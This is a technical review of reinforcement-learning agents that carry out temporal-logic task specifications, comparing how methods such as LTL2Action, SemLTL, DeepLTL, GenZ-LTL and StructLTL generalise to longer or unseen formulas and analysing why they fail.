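In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) describe a small racing car that learns a separate policy for each type of track segment, such as a left turn or a sharp right. If each policy learns only to reach the end of its own segment, the car may arrive there close to a wall and facing it, or enter the next segment in a state that did not occur in the next policy's training. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler problem, predicting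 an automaton's state after many steps. Its bound on how errors add up likewise requires accuracy on pieces cut from the long problems themselves.

To deal with this, Jothimurugan and colleagues train the policies against an imaginary opponent who picks the next subtask whenever the agent finishes one. The value of finishing in a given state is then the value of the worst subtask that could follow, so the car learns to leave each segment facing straight ahead. With finitely many states and actions, their procedure converges to policies that maximise a lower bound on the return for the worst possible sequence of subtasks. This guarantee covers sequences of any length, including ones that never came up in training. The convergence proof does not extend to their continuous-control versions, and the worst-case return may be low even with the best available policies.

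It is very poor in an example from Vaezipoor and colleagues. A small grid has two rooms, one with a blue and a red square and the other with a blue and a green square. Each room's door locks as soon as the agent enters, so the agent can visit only one. In each episode the task is either F (blue ∧ F red) or F (blue ∧ F green), with equal probability.

A myopic agent receives the same subgoal, "reach blue", in both cases. If it enters the room with the red square with probability q, it succeeds with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. In the experiment, the myopic agent succeeded half the time, while an agent that received the whole remaining formula learned to solve both tasks every time. The opponent used by Jothimurugan and colleagues would always choose the colour in the other room, so a policy trained against it would gain nothing by preferring either door.

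More training reduces compounding errors but not this limit, which already applies to a formula with two steps. Without such a trap, myopia mostly wastes steps. Jackermeier and Abate give the example of F (blue ∧ F green), where a myopic agent heads for the nearest blue zone even if another one lies on the way to green.

Giving the policy the rest of the task removes the ceiling of one half, but the policy then again receives inputs that were not in its training data. Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic agent has an easier learning problem and could reasonably be expected to generalise better to unseen formulas, but they did not find this in their experiments.

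### Combining skills by calculation

In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee that covers unseen formulas. This is possible because the agent interprets the formula by calculation rather than with a trained network. For each proposition, the agent first learns a value function, which estimates the reward each action will lead to for each goal the agent might end at. It can then combine these functions without further training, taking the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and". For "not", it subtracts the function from the sum of the highest and lowest possible value functions.

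The agent also learns a value function for each constraint, a proposition whose truth must not change on the way. With three propositions, there are 2^(2³) = 256 conditions that a task may require the agent to reach and another 256 that it may require the agent to maintain, but six learned functions are enough to build them all. For a new formula, a program constructs the automaton, plans which combined skill to use in each of its states, and passes the plan to the agent.

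Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that an agent built this way completes any task that a finite automaton can check on a finite trace, including tasks with avoid clauses, though it may not take the quickest route. They assume that the agent can reach the states the task requires, which a door that locks behind it can prevent. They also assume that actions have predictable outcomes, which removes the conflict between discounted return and the chance of success. The proof also requires exact value functions, but in the video game and continuous control task where they tried the method, the agent had only learned approximations. Errors in these can compound over a long formula, as they do for an agent that follows subgoals.

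## Experiments with agents that read the whole formula or automaton

*Skill Machines* calculates the answer, but most groups have instead trained a network to interpret the task. In one line of work, the policy receives an encoding of the whole remaining task, and only experiments can show how the network will respond to a new formula.

### One small network per symbol

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, built the policy from small recurrent networks, one for each operator and each proposition. Each network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a memory from one time step to the next. For each new formula, a program arranges copies of these networks in the shape of the formula's syntax tree. In the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ F blue), the "until" network is at the top, with "not" and "and" below it and the colours at the ends of the branches.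 At each time step, every network receives features of the agent's surroundings and exchanges signals with the networks directly above and below it. The state of the top network determines the action.

All copies of a network share the same weights, so practice with "green" in one formula affects every other formula that mentions green. The "until" network has no built-in definition of "until". Kuo and colleagues reasoned that a network used in thousands of formulas will earn reward in all of them only if it computes something close to the operator's definition. The agent receives neither a progressed formula nor an automaton state, so only the memories of the small networks record its progress.

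Kuo and colleagues tested the agent in two domains. In the Symbol domain, which has no map, the agent receives a formula over five symbols and chooses which of them are true at each of 15 time steps. The Craft domain is a 7 × 7 Minecraft-style grid where a robot can pick up resources such as gold or gems and take them to places such as a factory.

Random formulas made a poor test in both domains. In the Symbol domain, nearly every sequence satisfied most of them. Kuo and colleagues therefore discarded any formula that more than one sequence in a million satisfies. They also made new formulas by replacing a random part of an old one, and discarded the new formula if more than 10% of the sequences that satisfied the old one also satisfied it. In Craft, most random formulas were impossible to satisfy. For example, "always hold the gem" fails at the first step unless the robot starts next to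 a gem. Kuo and colleagues therefore replaced each proposition with "get closer to it until it is true" and gave the agent its distance from the target.

The agents trained on 10,000 formulas in the Symbol domain and 4,000 in Craft, each with up to 10 operators and propositions. Kuo and colleagues checked that no test formula appeared in training. One test set matched the training formulas in length, and the other two contained longer formulas. For comparison, they trained one agent that reads the formula as a plain string and compresses it into one vector, and another that never receives the formula.

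| Domain and agent | Training formulas | New, up to 10 symbols | New, 10–15 symbols | New, 15–20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol, one network per symbol | 97% | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Symbol, formula as a string | 65% | 74% | 39% | 23% |
| Symbol, no formula | 12% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Craft, one network per symbol | 73% | 67% | 52% | 57% |
| Craft, formula as a string | 54% | 59% | 36% | 31% |
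| Craft, no formula | 43% | 48% | 38% | 31% |

New formulas of a familiar length cost the agent 6 or 7 percentage points. Longer ones cost far more in the Symbol domain. If the agent made errors at a constant rate per symbol, a success rate of 90% on formulas with about 9 symbols would become 86% at 13 symbols and 81% at 18. The measured rates were 60% and 39%, so accumulating errors explain only a small part of the drop. (The longer formulas may also be harder to satisfy within 15 steps.)

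The Craft results are harder to interpret. An agent that never received the formula still succeeded on 48% of the new formulas, which makes 67% less impressive. The slight rise from 52% to 57% on the longest formulas is probably because they give an agent little more to keep track of. Their automata have 4.4 states on average, compared with 3.4 for the training formulas, whereas in the Symbol domain the average rose from 4.2 to 6.7. In both domains, the string-reading agent also did better on new formulas than on its training formulas, so the sets seem to differ in difficulty by several points, and small gaps between columns mean little.

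Agents trained on more formulas succeeded much more often on new ones. In the Symbol domain, 1,000 training formulas gave 65% success on new formulas of the same length, and 10,000 gave 90%. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to these results and predicted that about 24,000 formulas would bring success close to 100%. They estimated that there are about 10¹⁰ possible formulas of length 10, so 24,000 would still be a tiny sample. But a logarithmic curve keeps rising past 100%, so the fit must fail somewhere near the point they extrapolated to.

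### The design of LTL2Action

Vaezipoor and colleagues gave their agent, LTL2Action, the progressed formula at every step so that its network did not have to remember earlier steps. One part of the policy processes the observation, another encodes the formula as a vector, and a third uses both results to choose an action.

The experiments compared several encoders, including a graph network. In each of the network's eight rounds of message passing, every node of the syntax tree combines its own vector with those of the nodes directly below it. The final vector at the top represents the formula. The network has separate weights for the single branch under "not" or "eventually" and for the left and right branches under "and" or "until", so it can distinguish "yellow until green" from "green until yellow". It uses the same weights at every level of the tree and in every round, so it processes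 an "until" deep inside the formula the same way as one at the top.

The GRU encoder reads the formula as a string with each operator in front of its parts, so the running example becomes U ¬ yellow ∧ green F blue. The encoder has to learn which symbols belong together because its structure doesn't mark this. Both encoders have about 10,000 parameters, and the GRU trains two to three times faster in computing time. A third encoder, an LSTM, is a related recurrent network and gave results similar to the GRU's. Vaezipoor and colleagues also tried a pretrained version of the graph network, which they first trained on formulas without an environment to move through.

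One baseline was a GRU agent without progression, which received the original formula throughout the episode and needed another recurrent layer to remember what it had done. Vaezipoor and colleagues modelled it on the agent of Kuo and colleagues but did not give it a separate network for each symbol. It is therefore closer to the string-reading agent in the table above, and its scores are not a fair measure of Kuo and colleagues' design. Training adjusted its memory using only the last four time steps, although Vaezipoor and colleagues saw no improvement when they used more.

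The myopic baseline receives a code for each letter instead of the formula. The code indicates whether visiting that letter now would make progress on the formula, leave it unchanged or violate it.

On newly drawn formulas from the training distribution, the myopic agent and every agent with progression earned a perfect total reward on partially ordered tasks, but at different speeds. The discounted returns correspond to roughly 12 steps for the graph network and 15 for the myopic agent, so reading the whole formula saved about a fifth of the steps. On avoidance tasks, the graph network scored 0.98 and the myopic agent 0.88.

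### Twice the depth, or one more conjunct

Vaezipoor and colleagues then tested the trained agents on formulas that were deeper or had more conjuncts than those in training. The avoidance tests used the single sequences of six steps and the three parallel sequences of two steps described earlier. For partially ordered tasks, one test used two to four sequences of 15 steps, and the other used 12 sequences of three to five steps. The entries are total rewards, averaged over 30 training runs.

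| Agent | Avoidance: new draws | Avoidance: depth 6 | Avoidance: 3 conjuncts | Partially ordered: new draws | Partially ordered: depth 15 | Partially ordered: 12 conjuncts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GRU with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
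| GRU without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Progression made a large difference. A GRU encoder scored 0.89 on new avoidance tasks with progression and 0.32 without it. On formulas with three conjuncts, the GRU without progression scored −0.35, so it must have broken the formula in at least 35% of episodes.

For the graph network, doubling the depth of avoidance tasks cost nothing, while a third conjunct cost it a third of its reward or more. Part of the reason lies in the meaning of the formulas. Take a sequence of two steps:

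$$\neg a \;\mathsf{U}\; \big(k \wedge (\neg h \;\mathsf{U}\; j)\big)$$

The agent has to reach k while avoiding a, then reach j while avoiding h. When it enters k, progression turns the formula into

$$(\neg h \;\mathsf{U}\; j) \;\vee\; \Big(\neg a \;\mathsf{U}\; \big(k \wedge (\neg h \;\mathsf{U}\; j)\big)\Big)$$

The second half is the original formula, and it can't be simplified away because it allows traces that the first half rules out. If the agent now steps on h, the first half becomes "false" but the second half remains, so the agent can go back to k and try again. It loses the episode only if it also steps on a before it gets back to k. If the same letter were forbidden at both steps, a single mistake would make both halves false, but the generator never uses a letter twice in one formula.

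Before the agent reaches k, in contrast, stepping on a ends the episode at once. A single sequence therefore starts with one immediately fatal letter, whether it has two steps or six, and each completed step can add another fallback. A longer sequence mainly takes more time, and the agent had plenty. The graph network's discounted return at depth 6 corresponds to about 18 time steps, far below the limit of 75.

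When three sequences are joined by "and", breaking any one of them breaks the whole formula. At the start, the agent breaks it by stepping on any of three letters, which cover 6 of the 49 squares, compared with at most two letters in training and one in the test of depth. The agent also has to finish the first step of all three sequences before they all have a fallback.

Unfamiliarity probably contributes too. Vaezipoor and colleagues note that training included only one or two conjuncts, which is little to extrapolate from. However, the score of the myopic agent, which never has to parse a formula, also fell, from 0.88 to 0.58. Some of the drop must therefore come from the harder grid, or from a policy that has never had to avoid three letters at once. The experiment did not include an agent trained on three conjuncts, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from difficulty and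 how much from novelty.

The partially ordered tasks show that extra conjuncts by themselves do not make a task hard. Tripling the number of conjuncts from 4 to 12 left every agent with progression at 0.98 or 0.99. These tasks have no forbidden letters, and 12 random sequences start with about eight different letters in total, so reaching most letters on the grid counts as progress at the start. Even the GRU without progression, which did very badly at depth 15, scored 0.54.

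Only some agents handled deeper formulas well. The GRU with progression fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on the deeper avoidance tasks and from 1.0 to 0.29 on the deeper partially ordered ones. In the avoidance tasks, the cause may be the fallbacks, the alternatives that progression adds to the formula after each completed step. The largest training formulas and both kinds of test formula start at 29 symbols, but a sequence of six steps can grow to 104 if the simplifier finds no shorter form. The largest training formulas can grow to 59 symbols and the formulas with three conjuncts to 44. The graph network can process each alternative as a separate branch of the tree, while the GRU has to read one long string.

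In the partially ordered tasks, both the wider and the deeper formulas have up to 210 symbols, compared with 75 in training. The GRU still scored 0.99 on the wider formulas, where an agent can do well without reading closely, but 0.29 on the deeper ones, where only a few letters count as progress at any time. A score on "larger formulas" therefore depends heavily on whether the formulas are wider or deeper and on whether they contain avoid clauses.

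### Automata with labelled states

Formula progression with the ±1 reward cannot train an agent on tasks without an end, which is one reason to use automata. In 2024, before their theorems on automata, Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained agents that receive a set of finite automata, all of which must accept. A graph network encodes the set as a vector. They reasoned that every path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid steps, so they pretrained the encoder on "reach-avoid derived" (RAD) automata, which are made by randomly changing such a series. They found that agents with this encoder could carry out several classes of automata zero-shot and avoided the detours of myopic agents.

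Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, address a weakness of ordinary automata, whose states are identified only by numbers, by using a newer translation algorithm that labels each state with formulas. The main formula describes what remains to be done, as in progression. For "visit green again and again forever", the main formula never changes, so the state also carries a second formula, "eventually green", which tracks the current round. Each visit to green makes this second formula true and counts as an accepting visit, after which the formula resets. A program can build each state of the automaton when the agent reaches it.

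In the SemLTL agent, a program computes a fixed list of numbers from the labels of the current state and passes it to the policy network. The list has 762 numbers in LetterWorld and 138 in ZoneEnv. The agent has no learned encoder for the formula's syntax.

Many of these numbers come from a quantity called trueness, which estimates how close a formula is to being satisfied. The program treats each temporal part of the formula as a separate statement that could be true or false and computes the share of combinations that make the whole formula true. For "eventually green and eventually blue", one of the four combinations does, so the trueness is 0.25. After the robot visits green, only "eventually blue" remains, and the trueness rises to 0.5, so green gets a value of +0.25 in the first state. Blue also gets +0.25, and yellow gets 0. For "not yellow until green", green gets +0.5 and yellow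 gets −0.5. The policy therefore receives a direct signal of what to reach and what to avoid, whatever the length of the formula.

An agent given only trueness would be myopic, because trueness covers only the effect of the next label. A second group of numbers measures, for each pair of propositions, how much one matters after the other occurs. For the task "visit red, and eventually settle in yellow for ever", the value is 1 for yellow after red and 0 for red after red. A third group describes the formula's size, using measures such as the height of its syntax tree.

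Abate and colleagues tested the second group in a variant of the two-room grid that replaces the locking doors with one-way conveyor belts. With the values for pairs of propositions, the agent learned the optimal policy. Without them, it succeeded half the time, like the myopic agent in the original grid.

The features can be misleading because they treat the parts of a formula as independent. For example, "visit red and never visit red" has a trueness of 0.25, the same as "visit green and visit blue", although no agent can satisfy the first formula.

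SemLTL was trained on a curriculum, a schedule that moves from simple to more complex formulas. In LetterWorld, the curriculum ended with sequences of up to three steps, choices between up to three letters, and some endless tasks. In ZoneEnv, sequences had at most two steps. The tests used families of formulas with structures that training had not included. Many of them offer several sequences, of which the agent has to complete only one. In the family with local avoidance, each step has its own forbidden proposition, while in the family with global avoidance, one proposition is forbidden throughout. In the reactive family, the agent has to reach a goal and must also visit something else if it meets certain triggers on the way.

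| Environment and test formulas | Average automaton states | States built per episode | SemLTL success | LTL2Action success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: 3 alternatives, 3 steps, local avoidance | 233 | 5.4 | 99% | 57% |
| LetterWorld: 3 alternatives, 3 steps, global avoidance | 27 | 4.6 | 93% | 19% |
| LetterWorld: 6 alternatives, 4 steps, global avoidance | 1,072 | 6.8 | 91% | 12% |
| LetterWorld: goal with 8 reaction rules | 300 | 2.8 | 100% | 74% |
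| ZoneEnv: 3 alternatives, 3 steps, local avoidance | 83 | 5.1 | 93% | 66% |
| ZoneEnv: 3 alternatives, 3 steps, global avoidance | 18 | 4.5 | 84% | 38% |
| ZoneEnv: 8 alternatives, 4 steps, global avoidance | 1,162 | 6.7 | 79% | 39% |
| ZoneEnv: goal with 8 reaction rules | 107 | 3.0 | 98% | 74% |

Formulas with global avoidance were harder for both agents, even when they had the same number of steps and alternatives and a much smaller automaton. This fits the argument about fallbacks, since stepping on a globally forbidden letter makes every alternative fail.

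The size of the automaton is a poor guide to how hard a task is to carry out. SemLTL passed through only about seven states of an automaton with more than a thousand. But size matters for methods that need the whole automaton in advance. DeepLTL searches through all the accepting routes before it acts, and on all but three of the tasks in the table it did not produce an action within 600 seconds. On those three it did about as well as SemLTL. For example, DeepLTL succeeded 92% of the time and SemLTL 93% on the smaller LetterWorld task with global avoidance, and DeepLTL 98% and SemLTL 93% on the ZoneEnv task with local avoidance.

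The perfect score on reaction rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent can satisfy the rule "if the trigger occurs, visit red or blue afterwards" by reaching the goal without touching the trigger. SemLTL built 2.8 states per episode on average, including the start and the end, which suggests that it went straight to the goal in many episodes.

These tests also differ from the one that caused trouble in 2021 because they include alternatives. Abate and colleagues describe their local-avoidance family as the avoidance tasks of LTL2Action, but they join the sequences with "or", whereas Vaezipoor and colleagues joined them with "and". Each sequence added with "or" gives the agent another way to succeed instead of another requirement to meet, so the high scores do not show that SemLTL has solved the problem of a third conjunct.

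On tasks that end, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same progressed formula, so Abate and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to how each encodes that formula. In ZoneEnv, both agents trained on the same curriculum, except for the endless tasks, which LTL2Action cannot handle. But in LetterWorld, LTL2Action trained only on single reach-avoid sequences of up to three steps, while SemLTL also trained on choices between letters. The different training formulas may partly explain the LetterWorld gap, although Abate and colleagues say that a curriculum did not help LTL2Action there.

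SemLTL was compared with DeepLTL on endless tasks. In one family of ZoneEnv tasks, the robot must visit five zones in order and eventually settle in another. SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting visits on these tasks and DeepLTL averaged 914, though DeepLTL's results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 862). The two were close on tasks where the agent must repeat one of several five-step rounds forever, with 2.44 visits for SemLTL and 2.13 for DeepLTL.

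### An encoder that learns from its own reward

LTL2Action trains its formula encoder only with the signal that trains its policy. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) argue in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the representation unstable and slows learning. Their system, LOTUS, trains the encoder with a separate update.

Like LTL2Action, LOTUS progresses the formula at every step and converts the result into a graph. Its encoder combines a graph network, which treats different types of connection differently, with transformer attention, which lets distant parts of the formula influence each other directly. The encoder then samples a vector and adds it to the agent's observation. LOTUS treats the encoder as a policy and this vector as its action, so rewards can adjust the encoder directly while the agent's own policy trains with any standard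 algorithm. LOTUS covers only tasks that a finite trace can satisfy.

To keep the encoder stable, LOTUS uses a bisimulation metric, a measure of how differently two situations behave:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_{a}\;(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big|+c\,W_1\big(p(\cdot\,|\,s_i,a),\,p(\cdot\,|\,s_j,a)\big)$$

The first term compares the rewards R for the same action a. The second uses the Wasserstein distance W₁, a distance between distributions, to compare the probabilities p of what happens next. The balance between the two terms is set by c. Two situations are close if every action leads to similar rewards and futures. The encoder of Yalcinkaya and colleagues uses a related idea, placing two automata far apart if their rewards can diverge.

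Zhang and colleagues report that LOTUS improved generalisation by more than 25% in multi-task environments with deeper formulas or more conjuncts, and that its success rate on unseen manipulation tasks for a robot arm was 15% to 45% higher. These figures are gains over other methods, so they do not show how reliable the agent is. A 25% gain could be a rise in success from 40% to 50% or from 76% to 95%. The 25% figure also covers both deeper formulas and formulas with more conjuncts, and these two changes had very different effects on the graph network in LTL2Action.

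## Experiments with agents that read a sequence of subgoals

LTL2Action and similar agents use a network to interpret the formula. In another group of methods, a program converts the formula into a list of subgoals, and the network learns only to carry out such lists. A deeply nested formula becomes a long list, and these methods differ mainly in how much of the list the policy receives.

### From formula to subgoals

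For the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ F blue), a program first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton with the four states "start", "green done", "failed" and "finished". It has to translate each formula only once. Jackermeier and colleagues measured translation times of about 0.35 seconds for formulas two steps deep and 0.42 seconds for formulas twelve steps deep.

The program then searches the automaton for ways to succeed. It follows the transitions from the current state until a path returns to a state it has already visited, and it keeps the path if the loop contains an accepting state. In the example, it keeps "start → green done → finished" because "finished" is accepting and loops to itself. It discards "start → failed" because "failed" loops to itself but is not accepting.

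Each state on the path gives one reach-avoid subgoal. If $q_i$ is the i-th state on the path and $\delta(q_i, a)$ is the state to which label $a$ leads from there, Jackermeier and Abate define the labels to reach and the labels to avoid as

$$A_i^+ = \{a : \delta(q_i,a)=q_{i+1}\}, \qquad A_i^- = \{a : \delta(q_i,a)\notin\{q_i,\,q_{i+1}\}\}$$

In the state "start", green leads to the next state on the path and yellow leads off it, so the subgoal is "reach green, avoid yellow". In the state "green done", blue leads to the next state and nothing leads off the path, so the subgoal is "reach blue, avoid nothing".

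The policy acts on this list until the automaton changes state. When the robot enters green, the list shrinks to "reach blue". An agent given a twelve-step formula therefore starts with twelve subgoals and loses one at each step, so its last few lists are as short as those it trained on.

The policy receives a list of subgoals with no temporal operators or brackets, so F (green ∧ F (blue ∧ F magenta)) becomes a list of three targets. Conjuncts that the agent can pursue in parallel produce alternative lists, because the automaton accepts the steps in any order that respects each sequence. "Visit four colours in any order" gives 24 lists. Three parallel sequences of two steps, the type of formula on which LTL2Action did badly, give 90. Adding a parallel conjunct therefore makes the lists longer and the choice between them harder.

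Most of these methods choose a list of subgoals using a value function, a second network trained alongside the policy to estimate the reward the agent can expect from its current position. For the task "reach green or yellow, and never touch blue", Jackermeier and Abate show a layout in which yellow is the safer target, so a good value function gives the list that leads to yellow a higher score.

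The definition of $A_i^-$ is stricter than the formula. In ¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j)), an agent that steps on h after reaching k usually returns to an earlier state and can try again, but the definition forbids h. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every such detour can restrict the policy too much, so they forbid a label only if it would lower the estimated value by more than a threshold. Jackermeier and colleagues forbid labels that lead to a dead end or undo progress along the path.

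For an endless task, such as "alternate between green and blue forever", the path ends in a loop. The program repeats the loop a fixed number of times and then ends the list.

### How much of the list the policy receives

GCRL-LTL (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time. For a new formula, a program searches the automaton for the path with the lowest total of learned edge weights and gives the policy the next target on that path. According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method considers avoid clauses only when carrying out a step, not when choosing the path.

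DeepLTL's policy receives the whole list of subgoals. One network turns each set of labels into a vector, and a GRU reads these vectors from the last subgoal to the first, so the current subgoal has the most direct effect on the GRU's output. Each training episode uses one random list, with the usual reward of +1 for success and −1 for a violation. The curriculum starts with single targets and moves on to longer lists with avoid clauses.

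GenZ-LTL's policy receives only the current subgoal. During training, when the agent reaches a subgoal, it gets another and continues from where it is until it violates a subgoal or runs out of time. In ZoneEnv a subgoal takes about 100 steps and an episode lasts 1,000, so an episode can include about ten subgoals. The agent therefore practises starting from places where earlier subgoals ended, unlike the separately trained racing-car policies of Jothimurugan and colleagues. When several subgoals are possible, GenZ-LTL picks the one with the highest estimated value after subtracting a penalty for the estimated risk of a violation. It doesn't consider what comes after that subgoal.

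Guo and colleagues give three arguments for this design. First, a list longer than any in training is an unfamiliar input. Second, the number of possible lists grows exponentially with length, and LetterWorld's 24,576 subgoals form about 600 million pairs. Third, an agent with a limited view may not see its later targets, so knowing about them is of little use. When Guo and colleagues hid half of the environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded more often than DeepLTL and broke fewer formulas.

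GenZ-LTL can also abandon a subgoal that takes too long and switch to the best remaining one. The time limit is based on the longest time a subgoal needed at the end of training. Guo and colleagues tested this on the task ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), in a version of ZoneEnv where blue and green never overlap. They placed blue and green closer to the robot than magenta, so the value function usually picked the impossible subgoal of reaching blue and green at once. The other agents tended to get stuck. GenZ-LTL avoids yellow during the failed attempt, so it can still satisfy the formula by reaching magenta. Jackermeier and colleagues rule out impossible subgoals earlier, by telling their program in advance which combinations can occur.

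StructLTL, the agent of Jackermeier and colleagues, also receives the whole list of subgoals, each written as a small Boolean formula. Instead of the GRU, it uses an attention mechanism, which can give the later subgoals different weights when encoding the current one.

### Four targets instead of two or three

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on formulas from the DeepLTL study and on longer ones of their own. The DeepLTL formulas require the agent to reach about 2.5 targets on average in LetterWorld and 2 in ZoneEnv. The longer ones require 4 in LetterWorld and 3 or 4 in ZoneEnv, and they forbid more propositions. If an agent is equally likely to fail at each target, its success rate on the shorter formulas predicts its rate on the longer ones. The table compares this rough prediction with the results.

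| Environment and agent | Success, shorter formulas | Success, longer formulas | Predicted from errors adding up | Steps, shorter | Steps, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 80% | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| LetterWorld, DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 80% | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 97% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL | 88% | 70% | 80% | 305 | 606 |
| ZoneEnv, DeepLTL | 91% | 87% | 85% | 220 | 505 |
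| ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL | 99% | 98% | 98% | 255 | 409 |

Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's decline in success rate to subgoal lists longer than those it was trained on. But accumulated errors would explain about two thirds of the decline in LetterWorld and all of it in ZoneEnv, so these success rates are only weak evidence that the GRU misreads long lists.

GCRL-LTL's policy receives one target at a time, so no formula is too long for its input, yet its performance dropped more on longer formulas than that of either of the other two agents. Removing future subgoals from the input is therefore not enough to make an agent robust to length. GenZ-LTL has the same kind of short input but fails far less often per subgoal. Several of its features could explain this, including its treatment of avoid clauses as hard constraints and its simplified observations.

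The step counts do fit Guo and colleagues' explanation. DeepLTL was faster than GenZ-LTL on the shorter ZoneEnv formulas, which suggests that planning ahead saved it time, but it was slower on the longer ones. The averages include only successful episodes, but this probably does not explain the reversal, because the two agents had similar success rates on the longer formulas.

### Chains of up to twelve targets

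Guo and colleagues also tested plain chains in ZoneEnv, with the time limit doubled to 2,000 steps. Chains without avoid clauses had 4 to 12 targets. Chains with avoid clauses had a nominal length of 2 to 10, but this length includes the avoid clauses, so the longest had only five targets.

GenZ-LTL's success rate stayed high, and its violation rate stayed close to zero on the chains with avoid clauses. The success rates of DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL fell faster on the chains without avoid clauses, and GCRL-LTL did worst. LTL2Action, which receives the whole remaining formula, did better than both, which is some evidence against the view that a long input is itself the problem. Guo and colleagues attribute LTL2Action's result to the simple graph structure of these formulas. This is consistent with the earlier finding that its graph network performed well on fifteen-step sequences.

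The time limit probably explains some of the differences. On two ZoneEnv formulas with four targets each, GenZ-LTL took about 98 steps per target, DeepLTL 130 and GCRL-LTL 150. At those speeds, a chain of twelve targets would take about 1,200, 1,600 and 1,800 steps. GCRL-LTL would often exceed the limit of 2,000 steps even if it never made a mistake, and Guo and colleagues also attribute its failures to slowness. DeepLTL has more time to spare, but the limit may have caused some of its failures too.

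Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on lists of at most two subgoals, then tested it on random formulas of the form F (ψ₁ ∧ F (ψ₂ ∧ …)) up to twelve steps deep, with no avoid clauses. Longer formulas were harder, but StructLTL still had high success rates and did better than the baselines, LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL.

The design of the attention mechanism helps to explain why. Before the network converts its attention scores into weights, it subtracts a penalty from the score of step i:

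$$\text{penalty}_i = m\,(i-1)$$

If the learned scores were equal, step i would get $e^{-m(i-1)}$ times the weight of the current step. Jackermeier and colleagues set m to 0.5 in ZoneEnv-NM, so the second step would get 61% of the current step's weight and the twelfth 0.4%. In WarehouseEnv they set m to 5, so the second step would get only 0.7%. The learned scores can offset this penalty, but by default the network gives little weight to the distant steps it had not trained on. In WarehouseEnv, StructLTL may therefore behave much like an agent that receives only the current subgoal.

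The time limit also complicates this test. StructLTL needed 202 steps for a WarehouseEnv formula with three targets and 276 steps to visit four colours in ZoneEnv-NM, or 67 to 69 steps per target. At that rate, twelve targets would take over 800 steps, and Jackermeier and colleagues list a maximum episode length of 1,000. Slower-than-average episodes would run out of time, so some decline at depth twelve should be expected even from an agent that reads the formula perfectly.

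### When each extra stage brings another wrong turn

A myopic agent is better suited to the chains in ordinary ZoneEnv than to ZoneEnv-NM, where green zones vanish. Jackermeier and colleagues tested four tasks there that the robot fails if it enters a purple zone before a green one.

| Task in ZoneEnv-NM | Wrong turns on offer | Expected from chance | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
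| F purple ∧ F green | 1 | 50% | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| F ((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 1 | 50% | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 2 | 25% | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| F purple ∧ F (red ∧ F (yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 3 | 12.5% | 13% | 47% | 81% |

GenZ-LTL compares only the next subgoals, and the zones are in random places, so when purple and one other colour are both available, it should pick purple about half the time. The "expected from chance" column is calculated from this rate. In the last task, the agent faces this choice on the way to red, yellow and green, so its expected success rate is ½ × ½ × ½. The measured rates are within about a percentage point of these predictions.

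In this environment, success falls faster with sequence length when the later subgoals are removed from the input. Each additional stage then halves the success rate, however good the agent is at reaching individual zones. Timeouts do not help, because once green has vanished the agent has no alternative to switch to.

The agents that receive the whole list also did worse on the longer tasks. The last task gives lists of four subgoals, twice the maximum in training, and the value function has to give the highest value to the one of the four possible orders that ends with purple. DeepLTL did this much less reliably than StructLTL, and its results varied widely between training runs, with confidence intervals wider than ±20 percentage points on the last three tasks. A value function that misjudges long lists can make the agent follow the wrong list, even if the policy would have carried out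 the correct one.

Jackermeier and colleagues also retrained StructLTL with different ways of reading the list. A version that received only the current step learned quickly at first and then levelled off. A version with a GRU eventually outperformed it, and the attention mechanism did best. They ran this comparison in ZoneEnv-NM, where three of the eight finite-horizon evaluation tasks contain the purple trap, so it is better evidence for the value of planning ahead than for the effect of list length.

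### Telling the causes apart

An agent that fails on a long formula may have misread the long list of subgoals, made a small error at some stage, or run out of time. The overall success rate doesn't distinguish these causes, but the point at which episodes fail should. Misreading should cause failures early, when the list is longest and least familiar. Failures from small errors should be spread over all the stages, and an agent that is merely slow should fail near the end. The automaton already records how far each episode got, so researchers could check this without new experiments.

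A longer time limit shows whether an agent was merely slow, but in LetterWorld it would probably have made little difference. On Guo and colleagues' longer formulas, DeepLTL ran out of time in 23% of episodes, even though its successful episodes took only about 11 of the 75 steps allowed. Guo and colleagues ran every agent deterministically, and DeepLTL's policy has no memory apart from its list of subgoals, so if the agent returns to the same square with the same list, it will repeat the same moves until the episode ends.

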